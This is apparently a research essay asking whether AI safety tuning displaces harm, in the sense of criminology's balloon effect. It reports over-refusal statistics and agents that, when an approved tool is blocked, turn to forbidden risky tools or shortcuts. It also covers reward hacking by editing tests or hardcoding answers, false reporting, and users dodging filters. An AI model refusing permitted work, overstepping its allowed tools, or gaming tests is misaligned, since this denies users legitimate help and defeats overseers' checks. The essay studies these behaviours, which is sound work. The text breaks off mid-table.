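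A model's limited size restricts what it can learn, but it does not fix the total amount of harm. Learning to avoid one harm might leave less capacity for avoiding others, especially in a small model, while a model with spare capacity could reduce every harm at once. Some researchers had also attributed likelihood displacement to limited capacity. The experiments with "No" and "Never" count against that as a full explanation, since a model with a billion parameters has ample capacity to learn one word.

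### Over-refusal as a choice of threshold

Over-refusal can also look like conservation, but it is better understood as a result of where the model draws the line between requests.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signal from noise, gives a simple model of refusal. Suppose the chatbot gives every request a danger rating and refuses those above a threshold. Ratings for harmless requests follow a normal curve, and ratings for harmful requests follow another of the same width, centred *d*′ standard deviations higher. The curves overlap, so any threshold will lead the chatbot to refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

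Say the curves are two standard deviations apart and the threshold lies midway. The model then answers 16% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. To cut harmful compliance to 5%, the developer has to lower the threshold, and false refusals rise to 36%. If *C* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, the share of harmless requests that it refuses is

*F* = Φ(−*d*′ − Φ⁻¹(*C*)),

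where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The table gives *F* for several cases.

| Harmful requests answered | *d*′ = 2 | *d*′ = 3 | *d*′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 25% | 5% |

Moving down a column lowers one error rate but raises the other. The model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as you move to the right, so false refusals fall without any rise in harmful compliance. A developer who improves the model from *d*′ = 2 to *d*′ = 3 can cut harmful compliance from 16% to 5% and false refusals from 16% to 9% at the same time.

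Even within a column, the trade-off between the two errors is not constant. At *d*′ = 2, lowering the threshold to cut the share of harmful requests answered from 16% to 5% raises the share of harmless requests refused by 20 percentage points. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests this change prevents about 11 harmful answers and causes about 2,000 extra false refusals. That may be worthwhile for bomb-making and is surely too much for rude jokes, but in neither case does the new harm equal the old one.

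### What moves the threshold and what improves the model

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) estimated *d*′ for 13 models from how often they refused harmful and harmless test requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.79, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3.14, so the values in the worked example are realistic. The Claude and GPT figures are rough because they come from only 28 to 30 requests.

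They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. Every model was readier to refuse when the instructions put refusal first than when they put answering first. More explicit instructions also made models refuse more, but mostly by moving their threshold, since average *d*′ hardly changed, from 2.36 with vague instructions to 2.41 with the most detailed ones.

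Training can also shift a model's refusal threshold. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO raised a Llama model's refusals of harmful requests from 92.8% to 96.2% and its refusals of harmless ones from 22.0% to 31.3%. These rates give a *d*′ of 2.23 before training and 2.26 after, so the change was almost purely a shift in threshold. Training can also make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A Llama run with differently constructed training pairs refused 74.8% of harmless requests but only 89.3% of harmful ones, which implies a *d*′ of about 0.6.

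Better training data can improve the trade-off between safety and false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the usual safety response into a stock refusal and the reasons for it. Training on the stock refusals made models react to superficial cues, while training on the reasons alone cut false refusals with few losses in safety. The tuning method also matters. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that reasoning models tuned with one method, R2D, refused most harmful requests but often made many more false refusals. The paper's own method matched R2D's safety with relatively few.

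### Over-refusal across current models

If all models were equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differed only in their thresholds for refusing, those that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between the two errors across 21 downloadable models (*r* = −0.03). The table shows results for four of these models on harmful requests and on requests designed to look riskier than they are. The last column applies the formula to these results. It is only a rough guide because Al Hasan and Biswas counted a safe reply to a harmful request as a success even if the model did not refuse.

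| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Implied *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

Llama and DeepSeek look fairly similar in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they have very different thresholds for refusing. Qwen gives fewer harmful answers and fewer false refusals than Llama, while Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both. Comparing models cannot show what tuning did to any one of them, but it does show that a model can have a low rate of harmful answers without a high rate of false refusals.

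False refusals also affect some users more than others. On another test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, a higher rate than for any other group. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. If safety tuning caused this, it harmed some of the people it was supposed to protect. The harm would have been displaced to a different group of victims, though in a much milder form.

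Companies report lower false refusal rates for their own chatbots, partly because their harmless test requests are less tricky. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 handled 98.76% of harmful requests safely in 2025, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* gives 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and reports that refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.13% to 0.23%. If the tests were comparable, unsafe responses fell by about 1 percentage point while false refusals rose by 0.1 points.

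The trade-off is still visible where harmful and harmless requests look most alike. In tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A security engineer and an attacker may ask for the same program, and a model given only the request has little basis for telling them apart.

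## What does the moving: adapting offenders or shared features

When police close a smuggling route, smugglers who still want the money compare the remaining routes and move the trade to one of them. For the strict balloon effect to occur in a chatbot, something must similarly shift harm from one kind to another when a developer suppresses the first.

Training against one harm could raise another in two ways. The model may be pursuing a goal and try another way of reaching it. Or the two harms may depend on the same parts of the model, in which case training against one can raise the other even if the model isn't seeking another way to reach a goal.

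### The objection that a model has no offender

A trafficker who loses a route still has cocaine to sell, but a model that declines to write a threat is no more likely to write one for the next user, because its parameters normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. On this view, "interference" is a better word than "displacement" for a rise in another risk, because the developer has adjusted parts of the model that several behaviours share, and one of those behaviours has got worse.

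Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use criminology to organise tests of language models in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, but they accept much of this objection. People break rules for reasons that come from their histories, needs and relationships. A model has no life history, and it learns what is at stake only from its prompt and surroundings. Qi and colleagues therefore make claims only about how behaviour responds to conditions, not about motives.

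Interference still counts as displacement in the broad causal sense, though not in Gabor's narrower one. Telling interference from adaptation matters because the remedies differ. Stopping an adapting offender requires making every remaining route unattractive, while a developer dealing with interference may only need to protect the shared part once they find it.

Interference can look much like a balloon effect, even in programs far simpler than a chatbot. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training pictures. Other researchers had noticed that removing one shortcut can make a classifier worse on some pictures, and called this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

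In an invented example, a program has to tell cats from dogs, and most cat photos in its training set have a blue tint and a white border. It gives a photo 2 points for looking like a cat, 1.5 for the blue tint and 2.5 for the white border. It subtracts the same points for the tint or border typical of dog photos, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The developer then trains it to ignore the tint.

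| Photo of a cat | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Cat tint, cat border | 6 (right) | 4.5 (right) |
| Dog tint, cat border | 3 (right) | 4.5 (right) |
| Cat tint, dog border | 1 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Dog tint, dog border | −2 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |

The program now gets cats with a dog border wrong even when they have the usual tint, because the tint no longer happens to offset the misleading border. The errors make it look as if the program switched from one shortcut to the other, but the border still counts for exactly 2.5 points. In simulations, Alavi's version of this rule matched the direction of 99.4% of 19,200 changes in accuracy.

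Chatbots are much more complicated, but safety tuning could remove accidental protection in a similar way. Suppose a model's habit of giving vague answers also kept it from revealing email addresses. Training it to be more precise about medical risks might then increase privacy leaks, even though its underlying tendency to leak hadn't changed.

### Neurons with opposite effects on two risks

When Meng and colleagues compared models before and after a defence, they found that defences often raise risks they don't target. They then looked for shared parts inside three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They examined neurons, units that each compute a number, called an activation, from the text so far. In five of the seven cases they chose, the defence had raised another risk, though only slightly in one. In the other two, it had lowered another risk. In one case, training Llama-3.2-1B to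 be less biased had made its judgements about privacy differ more from people's.

They began by finding the neurons that matter to each risk. For each risk they chose a word that signals a risky reply, such as "Sure" in response to a harmful request, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of that word. If *v* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability of the word, the contribution is

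*v* ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*v*) dα,

where *P*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. In practice, this means raising the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and adding up the effects. Meng and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest contributions, between 0.3% and 2.2% of the total depending on the model and the risk.

In the Llama example, this gave 656 neurons for bias and 787 for privacy, with 132 on both lists. The model has about 131,000 neurons of this kind, so two random lists of the same lengths would share about four. Some of the overlap may come from neurons that make the model more agreeable in general.

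Meng and colleagues then raised and lowered the activation of each shared neuron and measured the effect on both risks. Raising the activation of 52 of the 132 neurons, which they call conflict-entangled, made one risk worse and the other better. Another 58 moved both risks in the same direction, and the rest had no clear effect.

To test whether the entangled neurons contributed to the rise in privacy risk, they ran the tuned model with these neurons reset to their pre-tuning activations. Tuning had raised the probability of the risky word from 0.14 to 0.55. Resetting the 52 neurons lowered it to 0.43, undoing 30% of the rise. Across the five cases where the risk rose, resetting undid 21.5% to 94.8% of the rise. Resetting the same number of random neurons in the same layers never undid more than 3.5%.

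Changes to shared neurons can also lower other risks. In the two cases where the defence had lowered another risk, resetting the neurons that pushed both risks in the same direction undid 27.5% and 37.7% of that reduction.

### Freezing the shared neurons

Meng and colleagues next tried to prevent the rise. They repeated the defence training until the target risk met the same standard as before, but froze the parameters attached to the entangled neurons at their original values. The table gives the score for the non-target risk, where higher means riskier.

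| Model and target of the defence | Non-target risk | Before | Ordinary defence | With freezing | Rise offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, fairness | Privacy judgement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama 1B, privacy | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama 8B, fairness | Privacy judgement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78% |
| Gemma 2B, fairness | Privacy judgement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |
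| Llama 8B, privacy | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |

Freezing between 52 and 165 neurons offset 35% to 196% of the rise. The 100% figure means little because the rise was so small. The Gemma result is more striking because its privacy risk ended up lower than before any tuning, while the defence still met its standard for fairness. That should not happen if a fixed amount of harm has to go somewhere, though the harm could in principle have moved to another risk, since the freezing results cover only one non-target risk per case. The models with frozen neurons scored slightly higher on a standard test of general knowledge than those with the ordinary defence.

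These cases show that shared neurons can cause part of a rise in another risk, but not how often this happens, because Meng and colleagues picked the cases to cover different patterns, models and defences. In one case, resetting the neurons left almost four-fifths of the rise unexplained, so other mechanisms probably contribute too. The resetting test measures the probability of a single word, a crude proxy for a harmful answer, although the freezing test uses the full risk scores. Meng and colleagues do not report freezing random neurons for comparison, but freezing 52 random neurons out of 131,000 would probably have little effect.

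Developers also can't predict a rise in another harm just by finding entangled neurons. In the case with the most, 185, a safety defence made Llama-3.2-1B agree with stereotypes far less often. The result depends on how training changes these neurons, which a list of them doesn't show.

### Similar conflicts in other models

Other researchers have found shared parts by different methods. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied fairness and privacy in four models with about 7 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of privacy questions that Qwen2-7B handled well from 74% to 79%, but lowered the share for fairness from 67% to 54%. They then returned to the original model and zeroed a small set of weights that mattered to both, sparing those needed for general ability. Fairness rose to 75% and privacy to 84%. Both also improved in the other three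 models, so the conflict does not come from a fixed total that the two have to share.

Not all of the fine-tuning results look like a trade-off. In Llama-2-7B, the same fine-tuning lowered both fairness and privacy, which looks like general damage to the model. An evaluator who measured only fairness could mistake this for displacement.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a conflict between truthfulness and refusal in Llama-3-8B. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity that leads to false statements and pushed the model the opposite way. The table shows what happened as they pushed harder.

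| Strength of the push | Accuracy on a truthfulness test | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Truthfulness and refusal partly depended on the same attention heads, the components that carry information between words. But the increase in harmful answers per point of accuracy varied widely. Going from 0 to 2 raised accuracy by 1.2 points and harmful answers by 1.4, while going from 2 to 3 raised accuracy by 4.6 points and harmful answers by 25.7. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced the conflict with a separate fine-tuning method that protected the features linked to refusal while the model learned.

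### Agents that take another route

The objection that a model has no offender who adapts applies to a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it is weaker for a model working as an agent, because an agent has a task to finish and can try something else when a tool fails.

Qi and colleagues tested this with seven open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen. Each model did simulated tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with a normal tool and a risky tool that the prompt warned it not to use. In some runs the normal tool worked after a short wait, and in others it failed permanently. Seven models and three scenarios gave 21 combinations, with about 100 runs of each kind. Permanent failure increased use of the risky tool in 18 combinations and reduced it in none.

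In most of these combinations, the models turned to the risky tool after the normal one had failed. In cybersecurity, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when the normal tool's failure was recoverable. When the failure was permanent, it used the risky tool in 42 of 102 runs, always after a failed attempt with the normal one. Three other models often went straight to the risky tool in cybersecurity without trying the normal one, so the normal tool's failure does not explain their behaviour. Use of the risky tool after a reported failure rose in 14 combinations and fell in three.

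The test also left the models little choice, whereas a smuggler can quit. When a model replied without calling a tool, the system prompted it to continue, so a model that avoided the risky tool could only keep going until it ran out of attempts.

Qi and colleagues tested eight kinds of pressure, such as financial losses and time costs, and found mixed effects. With the normal tool permanently broken, more pressure increased use of the risky tool in 28 comparisons, reduced it in 43 and made no difference in 97, though each comparison had at most six runs in each condition. In a separate test of false reporting, telling models that their own side stood to gain reduced the average rate of false records from 36.7% to 32.5%. An offender who weighs rewards against risks should usually offend more when there is more to gain. But describing a gain in a prompt may not give a model the motive that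 a real gain gives an offender.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found a similar pattern in ten models doing simulated office work. Blocking the approved way to finish a task increased forbidden shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37, while calling the task critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task and in only one if it didn't. This is good evidence that usefulness matters and that the models were not just drawn to a familiar kind of action.

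Even so, agents took no forbidden shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs where the approved route was blocked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took none in the entire study, and in one task it reported that it was short of funds and left the work unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all shortcuts, so the tendency to reroute differs a lot between models.

An agent may also switch to a harmless alternative if one is available. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, borrowed this idea from situational crime prevention. Eight models worked on coding problems with faulty tests that encouraged cheating. They cheated in 23.6% of runs with no intervention, 15.0% when they had a tool for reporting the fault, 9.7% when a written policy banned cheating, and 5.3% with both. The models solved about as many problems with or without the interventions,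 so they were not just giving up.

These experiments show that some agents reroute, but they don't test the balloon effect, which concerns what happens when someone blocks a harmful route. Qi and colleagues and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked a legitimate route and watched whether the agents would take a forbidden one. None of these experiments changed the models by training, either. Interference is currently the better-supported explanation for rises in risk after safety tuning, particularly since nobody gains anything when a model that has become less biased gets worse at judging privacy.

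Training itself can also cause rerouting, because it can settle on any parameters that produce the rewarded behaviour. This is how emergent misalignment persisted through two attempts to penalise its features. The rerouting preserved the original harm and did not create a different one. The same flexibility probably helps freezing to work, because training can still reduce the target risk in another way when some neurons are frozen.

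### An experiment to separate the explanations

If agents respond to suppression by finding another way to do the same task, suppressing one harm should increase whichever other harm best serves that task. If the cause is instead interference between harms that depend on the same neurons, suppressing one should change the others, whether or not they are useful to the agent, and some may fall.

Coding agents would be a good place to compare these predictions. In Gomez's experiment, a model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the test files. The written policy cut writing in the answers from 50 runs to 12 and test editing from 35 to 23. The model showed no sign of switching from one to the other, but the policy banned both. A better experiment would train an agent only against writing in the answers, then measure test editing and several unrelated harms.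 Before training, the researchers would use a method like that of Meng and colleagues to find which harms share neurons with the suppressed one.

| Harm measured after training | If the agent reroutes | If shared parts interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for the task, few shared neurons | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Useless for the task, many shared neurons | Hardly changes | Rises or falls |
| Useless for the task, few shared neurons | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

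Useful substitutes may also share neurons with the original harm. Both ways of passing a faulty test are cheating, so a model may represent them similarly. A rise in test editing could then come from either rerouting or interference, and the researchers would also need to vary the task to distinguish them. In some runs, they would make editing the tests useless for passing, as in the useless-shortcut condition of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. Rerouting should stop in those runs, while a rise caused by interference should remain. Giving the agent a way to report the fault should reduce rerouting more than interference, and freezing the shared neurons during training should reduce interference more than rerouting.

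The experiment would be feasible. About 135 runs of each version, not many more than Qi and colleagues used, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in test editing from 2% to 10% of runs. The experiment would also need a copy of the model trained for just as long on harmless material, because any extra training can change a model's behaviour. Meng and colleagues made such copies for four of their cases, using school maths problems. In one case, a fairness defence raised Gemma's misuse score by 56%, and training on the maths problems alone raised it by 20%.

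## Whether users take the harm to other chatbots or channels

Even if safety tuning doesn't shift harm from one category to another within a chatbot, users can still seek the harmful answer elsewhere. Someone who is refused can open another company's chatbot within seconds and get the answer there, so it appears in that company's logs instead. Comparing the first model before and after tuning would not reveal this.

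How much harm moves depends on how badly people want what they have lost and how easily they can replace it. Suppose tuning prevents *x* harmful conversations. A share *q* of the people affected look elsewhere, a share *s* of those find what they want, and each new conversation does *h* times as much harm as the one it replaces. The harm that moves is then

*y* = *x* × *q* × *s* × *h*.

If 60% of users look elsewhere, half of them succeed and the new conversations are just as harmful, 30% of the harm has moved. The strict balloon effect requires *q* × *s* × *h* to equal 1. This happens if everyone finds an equally harmful replacement, or if the replacement is harmful enough to offset the reduction from people who stop, as heroin was when it replaced OxyContin.

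### People who want help to do harm

For a fraudster who needs a convincing email, any chatbot that will write it is a nearly perfect substitute for one that refuses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 170 active chatbot users, found that they used 2.83 services on average and that only 17.6% used just one. The paper takes this as a sign that switching is easy. These were ordinary users, but switching is probably no harder for criminals.

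The most important substitutes are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. No company can close the account of someone who runs such a model privately, and people can remove its refusals, as someone had already done with the Llama versions that Krasnodębska and colleagues tuned. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

One developer's refusals can achieve only so much against a determined user, who may be able to use an open model instead. When a closed model is the first that can do something dangerous, its refusals may keep the ability from most attackers until open models catch up, and that may give defenders enough time to repair the software at risk. If open models could already do the same thing a year ago, the refusal mostly just inconveniences the attacker.

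Criminals do use these substitutes. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum offered WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that was reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. This suggests there is demand for chatbots that do not refuse, but it is weak evidence of displacement, because nobody knows how many buyers had first been refused by another chatbot. Criminals also resell stolen access to closed models, which suggests that some attackers still want to use those models.

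Other people who ask for harmful help are less determined. A person who asks in anger how to get into an ex-partner's phone may drop the idea after a refusal, like the burglars who gave up for the day. For such people, *q* could be low even though *s* is close to 1. No published study appears to have measured *q* for people whom a chatbot has refused, so the combined effect of the two kinds of user is unknown.

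### People attached to a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and some people want them very much. In a sworn declaration in October 2026, the chief executive of the company behind Character.AI, one of the largest such services, said it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it when active (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

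A year earlier, the company had barred under-18s from open-ended chats. It announced the ban on 29 October 2025, to take effect by 25 November, while facing several lawsuits that accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025). The ban should have been a good test of displacement, but there are no reliable public data on where the teenagers went. It is unclear whether the declaration's figures date from before or after the ban, and Sherwood News notes that the traffic tracker Similarweb does not report under-18s separately. The trade site Dataconomy reports that use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably after earlier safety measures, but those users may have moved elsewhere or lost interest.

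Some teenagers probably never left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the age limits as easy to evade with a false age and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a court filing in which state attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had said they were under 18. They also warned that the company may hold other minors' data as adult data. A teenager who returns by claiming to be an adult may be worse off than before the ban, because the limits meant for teenagers no longer apply.

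The ban also removed conversations that did no harm. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user describes a chatbot that continued a sexual role-play after the user said they were underage, and another says many teenagers mainly want comfort, creativity and help through hard moments. Teenagers looking for comfort could switch to a general-purpose chatbot, where *h* might be well below 1, or to a companion app with fewer safeguards, where *h* might be well above 1.

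The withdrawal of GPT-4o produced better evidence that users move elsewhere, though only from small groups. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, recount that OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of 1,482 protest posts (27%) expressed attachment to the model. Protesters are presumably more attached than most users, so the share among all users must be far lower.

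Several of the people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. One said the companion on Grok says the same things as before, "maybe a little less poetic". In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users likewise describe a companion as something they can move from one service to another. For people this committed, the other services are evidently quite close substitutes. But researchers who interview people about their AI companions are unlikely to meet those who gave theirs up when the old model disappeared, so the interviews provide little evidence about *q*.

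Other users adapt without leaving the service. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering ChatGPT's safeguards, an example of tactical displacement. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes users switching channels. After Apple's App Store removed the SpicyChat app and installed copies stopped working, users had to go to the service's website, which had the same characters but was less convenient.

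Safety tuning usually leaves most of a service unchanged, so content filters are a closer comparison than bans or withdrawals. The Reddit posts studied in *Technically Love* (2026) include a complaint from someone who used Character.AI to vent and found that the filter now blocked even comfort. Other posts ask for a good alternative, and one of the forums in the study is called CharacterAIrunaways. Filters evidently make some people look elsewhere, but posts like these can't show how many.

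If every provider faces the same restriction, users have fewer places to go. China came close to this in June and July 2026, when several services closed their companion features as national regulation changed. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that another service, Xingye, stayed open but offered minors fewer characters and shut them out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Some of the services that closed these features advised users to save their conversations first, but a saved conversation may not be enough to rebuild a companion elsewhere. Displacement should be smaller in China than after a ban by one company, unless users turned to foreign or downloaded models.

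### What happened to banned communities

The nearest precedent with counts of what people did after a restriction is Reddit's closure of hateful forums. In 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a smaller racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) matched each regular member of these forums with a similar user of other forums and compared the two groups before and after the closures.

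| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/CoonTown |
|---|---|---|
| Members who stopped posting on Reddit | 21.2% | 19.3% |
| Matched users who stopped posting | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Change in members' extra use of hate words (hand-checked list) | −91% | −81% |
| Same, with an automatically compiled list | −82% | −59% |

The last two rows show how far the gap between members and matched users shrank among people who kept posting. Former members became more active in hundreds of other forums, but the ban caused no significant rise in hate words there. Attempts to start replacements, such as r/fatpeoplehate2, ended within weeks. The word lists come from the banned forums, so a former member who switched to different insults would be counted as using less hate speech. Even so, this is good evidence against large displacement within Reddit.

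The study does not establish what happened outside Reddit. About 2,500 more members stopped posting than expected from the matched groups, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have moved these members' behaviour to other sites.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) covers two communities that did move. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting, and they went to thedonald.win. In November 2017, it banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and members set up incels.co.

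| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting in the 120 days before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting on the new site in the 120 days after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts in the 120 days before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts on the new site in the 120 days after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Immediate change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| Immediate change in daily active users | −65% | −116% |

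The immediate changes give the drop at the time of the move as a percentage of the average for the previous four months. r/Incels could drop by 116% because it had been growing fast and fell from a level well above that average.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise these drops. However, although far fewer people posted on the new sites, together they wrote almost as much as the old communities had, or more. The comparison is imperfect because some days of Reddit data were faulty and posting on thedonald.win jumped after police killed George Floyd in May 2020.

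The ban's effect depends on how much people would have posted without it. If r/Incels had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have averaged about 6,000 posts a day over the next four months. The new site averaged about 3,400, so roughly 57% of posts were displaced there. The same calculation gives 82% for r/The_Donald. A straight-line projection over four months is crude, and the study followed only one new site for each community, so both figures omit people who went elsewhere. Displacement was still large in both cases, though incomplete by this estimate.

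Among r/The_Donald members who kept their usernames, the share of posts that an automatic rater judged toxic also rose by about 32% after the move. The increase for r/Incels was 10% and not statistically significant. But the typical r/The_Donald member in this group posted about 43% less after the move, which suggests about a quarter fewer toxic posts per person (0.57 × 1.32 ≈ 0.75). This estimate is rough because the toxicity figure leaves out anyone who had no toxic posts on one of the two sites.

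Chatbot users may move more readily than forum members. People visit a forum for its other members, so a new site is less attractive the more of them stay behind. Someone who wants a phishing email loses nothing by switching chatbots without other users, so these studies probably understate displacement among people who want help to do harm. The studies may be a better guide to companion chatbots, because a user who leaves one can lose a shared history with the chatbot, much as a forum member loses company.

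### How to find out where users go

The Character.AI ban applied to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so researchers could compare them using records of app use on phones, which some market-research firms already collect from volunteers.

| Minutes a day | Character.AI before | Character.AI after | Other chatbots before | Other chatbots after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
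| Age 17 | 100 | 20 | 15 | 55 |
| Age 18 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 25 |

The ban cut the younger group's time on Character.AI by 80 minutes. Their time on other chatbots rose by 40 minutes, but 18-year-olds' time on them also rose by 10, so the ban accounts for 30 minutes of the increase. That means 38% of the lost time (30/80) moved to other chatbots. Phone records would also show which teenagers came back with a false age, whom the company might count as having left if it used only its own records.

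Minutes don't measure harm, so the researchers would also need to collect a sample of conversations from each service, which volunteers could donate, and score them all by the same standard. This would give them an estimate of *h*.

Character.AI may provide a second test if it closes. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the platform will close unless a buyer offers to keep it running. A closure would affect adults as well, and nobody could stay by giving a false age.

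### People in distress who meet a refusal

A person in crisis who is refused by a chatbot may turn to another chatbot, a friend, a helpline or nobody. *ai chatbots and teens' mental health* (Moen, 2026) cites a survey in *JAMA Pediatrics* from late 2025 in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Of those, 63.3%, or about 12% of the whole age group, had told no one.

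A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation*, argues that someone who discloses thoughts of self-harm and repeatedly gets only prohibitions and standard helpline details may conclude that they cannot talk about it there. They may then stop writing and continue to struggle alone, and the conversation would look to the company as if it had ended safely. The post offers no evidence that this happens.

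The worry is right only if refusals make people stop talking to the chatbot, those people find nobody else to talk to, and the conversation had been protecting them. The survey lends some support to the second condition, but it did not look separately at people who had met a refusal, and people who keep quiet about using a chatbot may still tell someone about their distress. The third condition depends on the chatbot. One that fails to notice a crisis, or agrees with whatever a desperate person says, could do more harm the longer the conversation lasts.

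None of this justifies giving details of suicide methods, and the post does not recommend it. The British gas case suggests that withholding a method can save lives even though others exist. It is still unclear what else a chatbot should say when it refuses.

Chat logs cannot show whether a person told anyone afterwards, because a log ends the same way whether they phoned a friend or sat alone. A randomised trial could test this. Every participant would get helpline details and no harmful information. Half would get a brief refusal, and the other half would get a reply that acknowledged what they had said, asked whether they were safe and helped them choose someone to contact. A week later, researchers would ask participants whether they had told anyone.

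If 37% of the first group had told someone, about the same share as in the survey, 1,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 42%. Detecting effects on self-harm itself would take a much larger trial because self-harm is rarer. The researchers would also have to try hard to reach participants who did not reply, since they could be the ones who had told no one.

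## Whether total harm falls, and how to measure it

The strict balloon effect requires the harm that appears elsewhere to be as large as the harm removed. Total harm can still fall when another risk rises or when a user gets the same answer from a rival chatbot, so neither is enough to show a strict balloon effect. To test for it, we need to know how much of the reduction the new harm cancels. Criminologists calculate this for burglary, and their method needs only a few changes to work for chatbots.

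### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring Geographical Displacement and Diffusion Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which Guerette and Bowers later used in their review. It uses crime counts from a target area, a surrounding area where offenders might go instead, and a control area that reflects the general trend. If *T*, *S* and *C* are the three counts, with 0 for before the scheme and 1 for after, the quotient is

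*Q* = (*S*₁/*C*₁ − *S*₀/*C*₀) / (*T*₁/*C*₁ − *T*₀/*C*₀).

Dividing by the control count adjusts for changes that affected the whole region. The bottom of the fraction is negative if crime in the target area fell relative to the control, and the top is negative if crime in the surrounding area did. So when a scheme has worked, a positive quotient means that its benefits spread to the surrounding area, and a negative one means that crime was displaced there. The table shows Bowers and Johnson's guide to reading the result, as reproduced in Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, and adds the matching version of the balloon effect.

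| Quotient | Meaning | Balloon effect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Benefits elsewhere exceed the direct effect | None |
| Between 0 and 1 | Benefits spread, but are smaller than the direct effect | None |
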